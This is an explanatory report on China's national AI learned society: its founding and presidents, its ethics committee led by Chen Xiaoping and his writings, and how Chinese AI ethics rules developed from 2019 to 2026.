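# The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence: its presidents and its role in AI ethics guidance

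## What is the CAAI, and who has led it?

The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI, 中国人工智能学会) is China's national learned society for AI. Its members are researchers, engineers and the institutions that employ them. They run conferences and journals, award prizes, elect fellows and advise the government. The society dates from 1981, and its president is Dai Qionghai, who works on imaging at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is not a ministry or a regulator and cannot make law. *Chinese Association for AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies around the world, lists the society among networks and collaborative platforms. The entry is labelled "non-binding" and gives one objective, to support AI research in China.

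The CAAI's views on ethics matter mostly because of who belongs to the society and what it can do for them. A Chinese AI researcher's career depends partly on titles, prizes and approved lists, and the CAAI issues all three. On 5 December 2026, at its congress in Chengdu, the society released a catalogue of recommended journals and conferences and a list of ten questions for AI research in 2027, according to *智聚天府 创启新程* (2026), a report by the news site Dazhong Wang. It can also recommend candidates for academician, China's highest scientific title, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU, 2022). These powers would not make CAAI ethics guidance binding, but AI researchers have reason to want the good opinion of the people who would issue it. The society formally took up AI ethics in 2018, when it appointed the robotics researcher Chen Xiaoping to set up a committee on the subject.

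### Founding and growth

The CAAI began in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, in September 1981, when AI research in China was barely under way. *The Development History of AI in China*, a textbook chapter on the Chinese e-book platform Zhangyue, begins with the National Science Conference of March 1978, where the government made the modernisation of science a national strategy. The conference gave an award to the mathematician Wu Wenjun for a method of proving geometric theorems by machine. From 1980 China sent many students abroad, some to study AI, and in the early 1980s the scientist Qian Xuesen and others argued for more AI research at home.

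The new society elected Qin Yuanxun as its first president at the Changsha meeting. Yu Guangyuan chaired a large symposium there on how people should understand AI, and told participants that AI was a newly emerging science which "we should actively support". The need for such a session at a founding conference suggests the field's standing was still in some doubt. The following year, the society launched the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence* in Changsha. According to the textbook, this was the first academic publication on AI in China.

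After that, the society grew slowly at first and then quickly. It opened a branch for intelligent robots in July 1993, and over the years added specialist committees for machine learning, pattern recognition, natural language processing and intelligent control, plus a working committee on AI education. In August 2006 it joined other societies in Beijing to mark fifty years of AI, and organised a Chinese chess match in which an Inspur supercomputer beat human masters 11 to 9. Ten years later it brought in more than twenty other national societies to mark the sixtieth anniversary.

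In 2009, the CAAI led a proposal asking the Ministry of Education and the national committee on academic degrees to recognise "Intelligent Science and Technology" as a first-level discipline. In China, that rank lets universities grant master's and doctoral degrees in a subject under its own name. The society could gather the professors, write the case and submit it, but only the state could create the discipline. The CAAI would be in the same position with an ethics proposal.

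By November 2022, according to SJTU, the society had 51 branches, made up of 43 specialist committees and eight working committees. It also held a 4A rating as a national social organisation. It had 111 fellows, a term mistranslated as "members" on SJTU's page. The page is describing the CAAI's highest academic honour, created in 2017, and elsewhere calls one recipient a "CAAI Fellow". The ordinary membership must be much larger.

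The society announced its first fellows around January 2018. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Zheng Nanning and Xu Zongben elected to be CAAI fellows* (2018) lists two of the university's academicians and five of its alumni among them. Much as in learned societies elsewhere, existing fellows nominate new ones. A commission reviews the nominations, an expert commission discusses and votes on them, and the society announces the result. The round that opened in May 2022 produced 13 new fellows.

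The society's main prize is named after Wu Wenjun. The CAAI's call for nominations for 2021 listed eight categories, including a top achievement award, prizes for natural science and for invention, a special prize for chip projects, and one for doctoral dissertations. Researchers could not nominate themselves. Provincial science associations, universities, large research institutes and large national enterprise groups could nominate, as could the CAAI's own committees and individual academicians. None of the eight categories was for work on ethics or safety. A paper on either might conceivably have competed under natural science, but the categories are a fair guide to what the society meant to reward.

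Universities often describe the CAAI as the only body of its kind. XJTU called it the only national association in the field of AI in 2018, and SJTU, more carefully, called it the only one in "intelligent science and technology" registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Both universities were announcing honours for their own professors, so neither had a reason to understate the society's standing. The claim is most accurate as a statement about names and registration, because AI researchers in China have always had other societies to turn to. The Chinese Society of Automation heard papers on character recognition at its 1978 annual meeting, three years before the CAAI existed. The country's computing society has its own committee on AI and pattern recognition, which co-organises a major machine learning conference.

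### How a Chinese learned society works

A national society in China deals with two state-linked bodies, one that registers it as a legal organisation and one that supervises its professional work. The China Computer Federation's charter, *中国计算机学会章程* (2024), describes the federation as a voluntary, academic, non-profit organisation. Under the charter, the federation accepts supervision from the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers it, and from the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which is in charge of its work. The federation also undertakes to set up an internal Communist Party organisation and provide what it needs for its activities.

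SJTU records that the CAAI is also registered with the ministry and is an official member of CAST. It therefore very likely works under the same double supervision as its counterpart in computing, although the year it came under CAST is unclear.

CAST is the umbrella body for China's national scientific societies. It has no close equivalent in most Western countries. Federations of scientific societies in Britain or the United States, for example, do not usually answer to a political party. CAST's charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), defines it as the mass organisation of China's scientific and technical workers, and as a "people's organisation" under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. In Chinese politics, "people's organisation" covers bodies such as the official trade union federation, through which the Party keeps in touch with a part of the population. CAST describes itself as a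 bridge linking the Party and government with scientists.

In January 2019, CAST issued general rules for all its societies, *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019). The rules require societies to serve scientific and technical workers, serve innovation-driven development, raise the public's scientific literacy, and help the Party and government make decisions on a scientific basis. This last duty gives societies formal grounds to advise ministries on subjects such as AI ethics. The rules also commit each society to Xi Jinping Thought and to the authority of the Party's central leadership.

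CAST's national committee elected a new chairman, Wang Guangqian, and 16 vice-chairmen on 11 July 2026, according to Zhang Lu's report *中国科协产生新一届领导机构，王光谦当选主席* (2026). Dai Qionghai is not among the 16. Wang told the new committee that CAST's services should follow wherever the Party directs its central work. A society in this system seems unlikely to publish ethics guidance that openly contradicts government policy. It could still act before the government does or add detail where officials have left matters open, which seems a more realistic test of its influence.

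Formally, a society's authority comes from its members. *Organization*, another Chinese national society's account of its own structure, describes the usual arrangement. A national congress is the highest authority. Between congresses, a council runs the society and elects a smaller standing council from its own members. A board of supervisors, which CAST's general rules call for, oversees the work. The CAAI also has a council, and its president's Chinese title, 理事长, means the head of that council. The post is therefore closer to a board chair than to a chief executive.

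The specialist committees sit below the council and, under CAST's trial measures on the branches of national societies, have no legal personality of their own. A committee may not adopt its own charter and may work only within the scope the society authorises, and the society is legally responsible for it. The council must approve the creation or closure of a committee and keep minutes of the decision. A committee must operate under the society's full title and may not put "China" or "national" in its own part of the name. So the CAAI ethics committee could not become an independent ethics council of the kind some countries have. Its authority comes from the CAAI, and a text it issues with the CAAI council's approval carries the name of the whole society.

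Who funds these activities is unclear. SJTU does not give the society's income or name the institution that houses its office. The society does run its large meetings with partners. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China organised the Chengdu congress on its behalf, and a district government in Hangzhou co-hosted a CAAI conference in 2020. Such partners probably cover part of the cost, but this is an inference from their role as hosts, and no accounts confirm it.

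### The presidents

Only three of the society's presidents are on firm ground, and a long gap separates Qin Yuanxun from the other two.

| President | In office | Field | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin Yuanxun | From September 1981; end date not established | Not established | Not established |
| Not established | Between Qin and Li | | |
| Li Deyi | In office by November 2019; start date not established | Reasoning under uncertainty; command and control | Major general; head of information sciences at the National Natural Science Foundation of China |
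| Dai Qionghai | By 25 July 2020 to the present (December 2026) | Computational imaging; stereo vision | Tsinghua University |

Li Deyi earned a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Hangzhou Dianzi University, where Li is an honorary professor, credits him in its profile *李德毅* (2019) with proving that relational database schemas and predicate logic are equivalent. His best-known idea is the "cloud model", a mathematical method for handling uncertain concepts. He also helped build large electronic information systems for the state. He held a general's rank and a senior post at the country's main funder of basic research, which made him unusually well connected for a Chinese computer scientist.

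The university posted that profile, which lists Li as CAAI president, on 4 November 2019. Tsinghua University reported that Dai opened the society's Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference in Hangzhou as its president on 25 July 2020. The handover most likely happened between those dates, though it could have been earlier if the profile was already out of date when it was posted. A 2026 call for papers, *ACAIT2026丨第十届亚洲人工智能技术大会征稿通知*, which the society posted on its account at the web portal NetEase, lists Li as honorary president and Dai as president.

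### Dai Qionghai

Dai works on computational imaging, in which a camera or microscope records light in a form that may mean little to the eye, and algorithms then reconstruct the picture. This partly avoids the trade-off between a wide view and fine detail that limits an ordinary lens. Of the instruments in his official Tsinghua University profile, *Qionghai Dai*, the most prominent is RUSH, a "macroscope" that records a very large field at high resolution and video speed. Tsinghua expects it to help with research on the brain and on how tumours spread. Dai also works on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from more than one view of a scene.

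The state has long backed his research. He won a grant from the national fund for distinguished young scholars in 2005 and a Changjiang professorship from the Ministry of Education in 2009. He also led a project under the 973 programme, the government's main scheme for large basic research. He won two state prizes for technological invention, a second prize in 2008 and a first prize in 2012, and a second state prize for scientific and technological progress in 2016. He is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

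Dai Qionghai is a professor in Tsinghua's Department of Automation, dean of its School of Information Science and Technology, and director of the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology. English sources call him the CAAI's director, chairman or president, but all three titles refer to the same post. His Chinese title is 理事长, as in Tsinghua's *戴琼海院士简介*.

Dai has also been a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, a role that involves advising the government but not making its decisions. Zhang Qingluan's *Tianjin Association for Artificial Intelligence Founded* gives him this title in its account of the launch of a city-level AI association by Tianjin University and the Tianjin Supercomputing Center. Dai promised the new association the CAAI's support with research exchanges, industrial cooperation, technical evaluation and awards. By March 2025 he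 was also editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Intelligent Systems*, which dates from 2006, according to Harbin Engineering University's *Leading Experts Collaborate to Elevate the Journal of Intelligent Systems* (2025). One of his deputies there, Zhao Chunjiang, is a vice-president of the CAAI, as is Hu Dewen of the National University of Defense Technology, who attended an editorial meeting of the journal.

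His public statements on AI are mainly about technology and industry. The fullest is a keynote he gave in Beijing on 6 July 2025 at CAST's annual meeting, which China Daily covered in *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025). Dai began with the speed of the field: ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and the Chinese model DeepSeek had reached 100 million in two weeks. To show what AI still did badly, he played a video of a humanoid robot that could do a somersault and climb mountains but failed to put objects on a table when something stood in its way. He attributed this to computer vision, arguing that engineers had modelled it on the visual system of cats, which was enough for locating and identifying things but fell short of human understanding. He said progress would need better neuroscience, which would in turn need better microscopes,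 a line of research that his own laboratory pursues.

In that speech, Dai touched on two issues usually considered part of ethics. He dismissed the worry that AI will take over human tasks, arguing that large language models cannot make decisions autonomously and depend heavily on human input. He also said that deep learning models are so complex and nonlinear that their inner workings are hard to explain.

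The first remark is less convincing now. In September 2026, at an industry forum that the CAAI organised in Shenzhen, Dai named agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as one of the leaps that are redefining the relation between people and machines. Sun Yang reported the speech in *2026第十五届中国智能产业高峰论坛举行* (2026). A technology that redefines that relation could replace some human work, and the 2025 reassurance depended on a limitation that agents have since reduced. Sun's report includes no comment from Dai on this.

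The second remark has held up better, and it is the closest Dai comes to a safety issue in these speeches. If nobody can explain why a model reached its answer, a patient or loan applicant has little basis for challenging it, and an engineer can't easily tell when the model will fail. Dai treated this as a technical difficulty. In China Daily's account, he did not say what developers should do about it, or whether some uses should wait until they can explain their systems.

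In Shenzhen, he mainly stressed usefulness, telling the forum that a technology's survival depends on whether it solves real problems and creates real value, as well as on its breakthroughs. The mention of safety in Sun's report came from an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, who included "safety governance" among the ministry's aims for the coming five years.

Dai was still president on 5 December 2026, when he opened the Chengdu congress in front of more than a thousand people. He said that competition in AI comes down to competition in basic research and talent, and, according to Dazhong Wang, he treated training people as equal in importance to technology. He also hoped the meeting would add to Chengdu's industrial and "governance" capacity, but that refers to how the city is run and has no direct bearing on rules for AI.

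The president of the CAAI set out no specific position on AI ethics or safety in these three speeches. They are weak evidence of his overall views, because a scientist would not necessarily raise the subject at an industry forum or a congress on research and teaching. As a State Council counsellor, he may also give advice that newspapers never report.

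## What ethics guidance has the CAAI produced?

The CAAI set out in 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI in China, but it does not seem to have published any by 2021. Three surveys of the field published between 2020 and 2022 describe documents from government committees, institutes and companies, but mention no CAAI guideline. The chair of the society's ethics committee, Chen Xiaoping, published on the subject under his own name, and his work gives some idea of what a CAAI guideline might have contained.

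### The committee

Chen directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). He is known for building robots meant to live among people, such as KeJia, a service robot that has won international awards, and Jia Jia, a lifelike humanoid. In Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019), he said that many AI applications could act autonomously, and that no one knew for sure what risks a humanoid robot might bring into daily life.

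The committee held its first conference in 2018 and planned to meet again the following May, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines*. People from AI research, industry, sociology and law took part in its discussions. Chen spoke to the newspaper soon after He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, shocked the world by announcing the first gene-edited babies. Chen hoped AI ethics would attract similar attention, but he said AI differs from gene editing because its risks lie mostly in its applications and not in the technology itself. On this view, a committee can write guidance one industry at a time and leave basic research alone, which is roughly what Chen planned.

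The committee's formal status is less clear. Hou Naizhen's 2022 survey of Chinese AI ethics research for Japanese readers, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, dates the committee's founding to 26 May 2019, but an article by Chen in December 2019 still gave his title as head of a "preparatory" committee. The most likely explanation is that the group began work in 2018 and the council approved it later. The committee's name also varies. Xinhua called it the Professional Committee for AI Ethics, and Hou in one place adds "morality" to the name. Neither source names any member apart from Chen.

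The committee did have prominent supporters. Li Deyi, then the CAAI's president, told the society's conference in Nanjing in May 2019 that he had great expectations for the committee and hoped for contributions from overseas. Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019) quotes three foreign scholars who favoured working with Chinese researchers, among them Wendell Wallach of Yale and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft. Chen also said that research leaders at Microsoft, the news company Jinri Toutiao, the China Robot Industry Alliance and a Berggruen research centre at Peking University had expressed support. They were supporting a plan, since there was not yet a text to sign.

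### What became of the plan

Chen described the plan to Xinhua in January 2019. The committee would first study five areas: data services, AI in medicine, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing and robots for elder care. It would then publish the research and submit a draft of the guidelines to policy-makers. He warned that this would take quite a while.

The studies had apparently begun by then. The South China Morning Post reported that the committee was looking into data privacy, medicine, self-driving cars and elder care, and that Chen considered elder care particularly urgent. Published results are also easiest to find on elder care, but the one found is a proposal in a 2021 paper that Chen wrote alone.

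The committee seems to have made no research public in its first two years. Hou, who last checked the web sources in March 2021, could not confirm any concrete results, though he expected the committee to become an important centre for AI ethics research in China.

There is also no record of the CAAI sending a draft to policy-makers. This is weaker evidence, because a society can give a ministry a draft without announcing it. But in June 2019, five months after Chen described his plan, the national AI governance committee issued eight governance principles of its own, which would have made a general CAAI draft much less useful to the government.

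Two other surveys support Hou's finding. Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, reviewed the principles that Chinese bodies had issued and the technical research meant to put them into practice. (This Wu Wenjun is not the mathematician after whom the CAAI named its prize.) They discussed principles from the national committee, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the internet company Tencent, but none from the CAAI. Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021), in *Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems*, listed Chinese documents from January 2018 to September 2021. Their list runs from a standards institute's white paper to the national committee's ethical norms and includes nothing from the CAAI. They offered the list as examples, so it can't prove that no CAAI guideline existed,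 but a guideline from the national AI society would have been an obvious example to include.

The CAAI did publish in other areas. In 2021, it issued a report with two Tsinghua institutes on the development of AI from 2011 to 2020, according to the reference list of the book *人工智能安全* ("AI Safety"). The report's title suggests that it covered the field in general.

It is unclear what the society has issued since then. It might have published a white paper on ethics, a statement on large language models, or a group standard, which is a voluntary technical standard that a Chinese association can issue in its own name. All three surveys came out before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so they could not have covered a CAAI response to it.

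### Chen's account of AI ethics

Chen's first sketch of a guideline, which he gave to Xinhua in June 2019, had three levels. The top level was a basic mission that would stay the same for a long time. The middle level was a set of ethical rules that followed from the mission. The bottom level was compulsory codes of practice for particular applications, including technical norms, product standards and industry regulation. The CAAI could have written the mission and the rules by itself, but it would have needed the state or a standards body to make any code compulsory.

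Chen sees the mission as maximising benefits as well as restraining harm. If AI could relieve a shortage of carers, he would also consider it an ethical problem not to develop it for that purpose.

He set out his reasons in an article of December 2019, which Hou summarises. It takes up three public fears:

- **AI comes to rule over people.** Chen thought this implausible in the short term, because AI specialists had not predicted it and there was no firm evidence that it must happen. In the long term, people should face the risk and study it scientifically instead of speculating.
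- **Immature technology harms its users**, for instance through breaches of privacy or unfair decisions. He accepted that this was already happening, and blamed a lack of rules and a poor understanding of ethics among scientists, companies and regulators.
- **AI takes people's jobs faster than they can find new ones.** He replied that much simple, mechanical work is contrary to human nature and that firms were already struggling to fill such jobs, so the use of AI had become unavoidable.

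His reply on jobs is the least satisfying of the three. A labour shortage in some factories does little to help a clerk or driver whose occupation is shrinking. On harm to users, he argued that new industries always bring problems, that only further development can remove them, and that slowing an industry down delays the solution. A fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018 is a difficult case for this argument. According to Zhang, Zhang and Tan, the car's sensors had not failed, but Uber had chosen to make the software ignore obstacles it classified as things like leaves or plastic bags, so that passengers would be more comfortable. Further development might eventually have exposed that mistake, but a rule about trading safety for comfort could have prevented it.

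The same article describes a cycle in which companies turn research results into products, and the products create new social needs that lead to more research. Ethical principles and detailed rules are supposed to guide this cycle. Chen wanted two separate kinds of research department, one to develop technology within the rules and the other to write and improve the rules.

Chen's 2020 paper, whose title translates as "The goals, tasks and path of building AI ethics: six issues and their grounds", appeared in the journal 哲学研究 (*Philosophical Research*). Hou points out that Chen left the two departments out of this version. Chen replaced them with a change in the purpose of innovation, from "traditional innovation", which values only economic benefit, to 公义创新, literally "public-righteousness innovation", which Chen renders in English as "Gong-Yi innovation". It values social as well as economic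 benefit and allows for different cultural traditions.

The paper also discusses robots that display emotion. Chen expected part of the public to accept them in the near future, because people usually neither care whether a robot's feelings are real nor carefully distinguish its emotions from a person's. He wrote that specialists could hardly endorse this attitude, but he left open whether society should accept it or try to correct it. Earlier in 2020, he had told a science newspaper about an experiment with the robot Jia Jia. The participants clearly felt that it was neither a person nor a thing, and Chen suggested that a third category of being might be emerging.

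Chen (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence: Applicability, Risk Analysis, and Innovation Mode Upgrading*, gave the fullest version of the argument. It starts from closedness, his term for the idea that existing AI works only in closed settings. The board game Go, which he discusses, illustrates this. A player has at most 362 options, one for each of the 361 points on the board plus a pass, and the rules never change. A program can master Go because people have already fixed everything that matters, so Chen concluded that its ability does not come entirely from its own learning.

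He then traced familiar ethical problems, such as the loss of privacy, to three causes: codes of practice lag behind the technology, designers are bad at predicting long-term effects, and the traditional way of designing products has "ethical non-closedness". The last term seems to mean that engineers specify what a product must do and leave moral questions out of the specification.

Chen attributed these causes to a deeper one, the kind of innovation that the economist Joseph Schumpeter described, in which entrepreneurs combine resources in new ways to make a profit. He argued that the limits of this model produce many ethical risks and keep AI from being applied to major social problems. He again proposed Gong-Yi innovation as the remedy, with elder care as the example.

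Closedness is less convincing as a general claim about AI than it was in 2021, because large language models now handle many requests that nobody listed in advance, and the agents that Dai Qionghai described in 2026 go further. Closedness remains a useful test for a single product, because its maker can ask which conditions the machine depends on and what happens when they fail. The point about profit does not depend on the state of the technology.

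Chen also took these ideas into teaching. USTC's AI ethics website recommends the textbook 人工智能伦理导引 (*An Introduction to AI Ethics*), along with his two papers and an interview on Gong-Yi innovation. The other recommendations, which match his interests, include several papers on value-sensitive design (building moral values into a product from the start) and a book on ageing populations.

None of this is CAAI policy, and nothing indicates that the CAAI's council approved any of these writings. Hou understandably uses the December 2019 article to show the position of Chen "or" the committee, since the article listed Chen's committee title beside his university title.

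### An elder-care robot

To see how the framework would work, suppose a company wants to sell a robot to help an 85-year-old woman who lives alone. The robot brings her medicine and calls for help if she falls.

The project fits Chen's mission because it could let her stay at home safely. The first obstacle is that a flat, unlike a Go board, is not closed. She may move the pill box, a visitor may leave a bag on the floor, or the cat may sleep in the doorway. The humanoid in Dai's 2025 video had this kind of trouble. The company could narrow the robot's job, perhaps to one room and one type of pill box, until the setting is closed enough for the robot to be reliable. If the company can't do this, it should not sell the robot for that purpose.

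The ethical rules would then call for safety and privacy, and the codes of practice would have to turn these into specific requirements, such as how hard the arm may press, how long the company may keep video from the camera, and who must answer an alarm at night. Someone should also ask at the design stage whether her son may watch the video without her agreement, which an engineer could easily miss if the specification covers only pills and falls.

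Over several years she may grow fond of the robot. If Chen is right, she will know that it is not a person and may not care. Her family might see this as a comfort or as a reason to visit less often, and his framework does not settle which response is right.

A company that seeks only profit will build robots for customers who can pay, but many of the people who most need care have small pensions. Gong-Yi innovation would count the benefit to these people as part of a product's success. Someone would still have to measure that benefit and pay for it, which seems to be the hardest part of the proposal to put into practice.

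### Two other texts from 2019

While the CAAI was preparing its guidelines, other Chinese bodies published theirs. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* came out on 25 May 2019, one day before the date Hou gives for the founding of the CAAI committee. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release. The first-day endorsers included Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industrial technology alliance. The incomplete list of named endorsers does not include the CAAI. Zeng also joined the national AI governance committee in 2019, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*.

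The text has 15 principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Developers should respect privacy, dignity and autonomy, reduce bias and make their systems easier to explain. Users should know enough to avoid misusing a system and be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens. The final principle encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, a long-term focus that was unusual for a general ethics text in 2019.

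The second text was a draft for comment from the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published an English version, *Translation* (2019), that June. The draft's 18 articles are promises by the companies, universities and institutes that would sign it. Signatories would keep their systems under human supervision, so that a person could promptly take over, and would make it possible to identify who was responsible for any harm. They would also carry out ethics reviews and help to write technical standards. They would accept "society's supervision", but the draft does not provide for inspectors or penalties.

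The treatment of jobs illustrates the difference in approach. The Beijing principles advise caution about applications that could have a huge effect on employment. Under the alliance's draft, signatories would help retrain workers whom AI has replaced. Chen, writing some months later, stressed that the use of AI was unavoidable and that much of the work it would take over was work people did not want.

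Neither text goes into detail about particular industries. The Beijing principles call for more specific guidelines for different fields, and the alliance's draft supports separate norms for each industry. Chen had planned this kind of work in January 2019. Detailed CAAI guidance on medical AI or care robots would still have been useful after both texts appeared, though there was little need for another list of general principles.

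### Objections to voluntary guidance

Engineers often complain that ethical principles are too vague to follow. For example, a guideline to "be fair" does not specify which definition of fairness a programmer should use. Wu, Huang and Gong describe several definitions that researchers use, some of which are incompatible. Group fairness requires a lender's software to approve applicants from two groups at the same rate, while individual fairness requires it to treat similar applicants alike. If one group has lower incomes on average, equal approval rates may mean accepting one person and refusing another with the same income.

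They propose turning principles into software specifications. A team would choose its measure of fairness when it defines the task, check the training data for bias, and test the finished model against the measure. It would redesign any model that failed and keep monitoring the others after release. Chen's codes of practice serve a similar purpose. But choosing the measure is still a moral decision, and an engineering process can only ensure that someone makes it.

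This leads to the opposite complaint, that technical guidance leaves out ethics. Hou mentions a critic who accused the Shanghai Declaration, a 2019 statement by young Chinese scientists, of reducing ethical questions to technical ones. This criticism applies less to Chen than to most, because he puts much of the blame on how companies innovate.

The most serious objection to voluntary guidance is that companies can ignore it whenever it is expensive to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021) call for a framework that combines ethics with law and policy, and for regulators to widen its scope in stages as the technology advances. Zhang, Zhang and Tan accept that law is necessary but argue that guidelines should come first, because AI changes too quickly for anyone to describe all its risks in advance, and that lawmakers can add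 binding rules as they learn more. The three also want national guidelines, regular risk assessments of new applications, and ethics committees inside companies and research institutes.

Their defence holds only if binding rules eventually follow, and in China some have. In April 2026 the government released trial measures on ethics review. The earlier draft, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires technology companies, universities and other developers to set up an ethics review committee or pay an outside body to do the review. To judge a care robot or a diagnostic program, those committees will need detailed criteria, which a learned society could still write.

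## How do the CAAI's forums and state ties connect it to China's AI rules?

The CAAI regularly hosts officials at its conferences, and its supervisor, CAST, co-signed the 2026 rules on AI ethics review. Neither connection has led to a rule signed by the CAAI itself. The 2026 rules let learned societies write guidelines, help with standards and train people, so the CAAI has more room to contribute than it had in 2019.

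### The conferences

The society held its China AI Conference (CCAI) in Chengdu on 5 and 6 December 2026, together with the annual meeting of the deans of China's AI schools. The conference had eleven keynotes and more than thirty smaller forums. The forum topics included the safety of large models, robots, unmanned systems and the organisation of AI as a university subject, according to a preview published nine days earlier, Xinwen Chenbao's *2026中国人工智能大会（CCAI2026）举办* (2026).

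None of the eleven keynote titles that Dazhong Wang lists mentions ethics or safety. The speakers covered topics including agents, chips, power-grid simulation and an AI system for burning municipal waste. A talk can still be relevant to safety when its title doesn't mention it. Sun Fuchun, a vice-president of the CAAI, spoke on "non-stationarity" in robots, roughly the problem that a machine's surroundings keep changing, and a care robot that handles this badly is unsafe. Dazhong Wang's article, which reads much like a press release, includes nothing from the forum on large-model safety, so it is unclear whether the speakers there discussed duties for developers or only technical defences.

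The main government speaker was Weng Qiwen, who runs a centre for small and medium-sized companies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The centre and the CAAI launched a "strategic cooperation" at the opening ceremony, and Weng listed standards among the areas for joint work. The cooperation could matter for ethics later, because the 2026 rules provide for more help to small companies with ethics review. Weng did not mention ethics in the remarks that Dazhong Wang reports.

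The China Computer Federation gave safety a much more prominent place when it met in the same city six weeks earlier. Yang Chen's report *第二十三届中国计算机大会在成都开幕* (2026) describes a main forum on the security challenges of AI agents, where speakers discussed how to verify an agent's identity, who is responsible for what it does, and how companies that adopt agents on a large scale might lose control. The federation's conference was far bigger, with over 11,000 registrations and 167 specialist forums, so it would be expected to have more safety sessions, but it also gave the subject one of its only three main forums.

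The CAAI's China intelligent industry summit, held in Shenzhen in September 2026, was more commercial. Hua Xuchu of the Guangdong provincial science association promised to support academic exchange and cooperation between researchers and industry. The summit had twelve specialist forums, and the topics Sun mentions range from computing infrastructure to space technology but do not include ethics. Local government in Hangzhou has supported the society's third large meeting, the Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference, but it is unclear how much of that conference's programme concerns ethics.

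The CAAI used its 2019 Nanjing conference to promote its ethics committee, but no regulator appears to have adopted a text from a CAAI meeting. The two lists the CAAI released in Chengdu are for researchers.

The industry ministry launched an international action plan on AI ethics at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026). The plan urges countries to sort AI risks by type and level and to cooperate on managing them. Xinhua credits the ministry and unnamed "relevant parties" with guiding the plan and does not mention the CAAI.

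### The rules from 2019 to 2026

China's AI ethics documents became more binding over these seven years. CAST joined the issuers when the documents began to cover formal review, but the CAAI issued none of them.

| Document | Issued by | Binding? | CAST among the issuers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principles, June 2019 | National AI governance committee | No | No |
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | National AI governance committee | No | No |
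| Opinions on science and technology ethics, March 2022 | General offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | As policy for officials to carry out | No |
| General ethics review measures, September 2023 | Ten bodies | Yes | Yes |
| AI ethics review measures, draft of August 2025 | Eleven bodies | No, a draft for comment | Yes |
| AI ethics review measures, final text of March 2026 | Ten bodies | Yes | Yes |

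The eight principles of 2019 cover harmony, fairness, sharing the benefits, privacy, security and control, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance", which means adjusting oversight as the technology changes. Under the last principle, research into the risks of more advanced AI should also continue. In the English version, DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), the committee signs as a body and lists no members. The text does not name the CAAI. It includes learned societies only under the general term "social organizations", one of many groups that should work together.

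The 2021 norms are more practical. They set six basic requirements: human welfare, fairness, privacy, human control, accountability and better knowledge of ethics. They also set eighteen specific requirements, with five for managing AI, four for research and development, four for supplying it and five for using it. Suppliers, for example, should tell users when a product contains AI and give them a simple way to opt out. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* notes that the document has no enforcement procedure or punishments.

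Article 24 is the most useful part of the norms for the CAAI. Under the Chinese text, associations and learned societies may write more specific ethical norms based on the national ones. Chen had planned this kind of guidance two years earlier. The article also gives the same permission to companies, universities and government departments.

The opinions of March 2022 came from a much higher level, the Party and State Council offices, which told every region and department to carry them out. They cover all of science and technology. The Chinese text calls for a system of ethics governance in which many parties take part, which could include learned societies. According to a translator's note in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, the science ministry's 2021 draft was titled "Guiding Opinions", and the final title, "Opinions", carries less authority.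 The later review rules still cite the opinions as part of their basis.

*科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) set up ethics review for science in general. Article 4 requires organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to have an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas. The AI measures of 2026 adapt this procedure to algorithms, training data and automated decisions.

When the ministries revised the draft AI measures, they made privacy a separate subject of review and barred a service centre (an outside body that reviews projects for others) from both reviewing and re-examining the same project. They also seem to have weakened one requirement. In CSET's translation of the draft, developers had to assess the risks from misuse and abuse of their technology as well as from its intended use, while the final text covers only the risks from expected applications. Neither version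 shows who asked for these changes. The CAAI could have commented on the draft without leaving any public trace.

### What CAST's signature means

CAST is the last of the ten signatories on the notice that issued the final measures, which GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* reproduces. After the draft, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Financial Regulatory Administration dropped off the list of issuers, and the Ministry of Education joined it. The notice also goes to provincial science associations, CAST's local counterparts, which are among the many local bodies that must carry out the rules.

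This gives the CAAI another reason not to issue guidance that contradicts China's AI rules. CAST also has a reason to pass work down to the CAAI, such as suggesting reviewers or preparing a standard.

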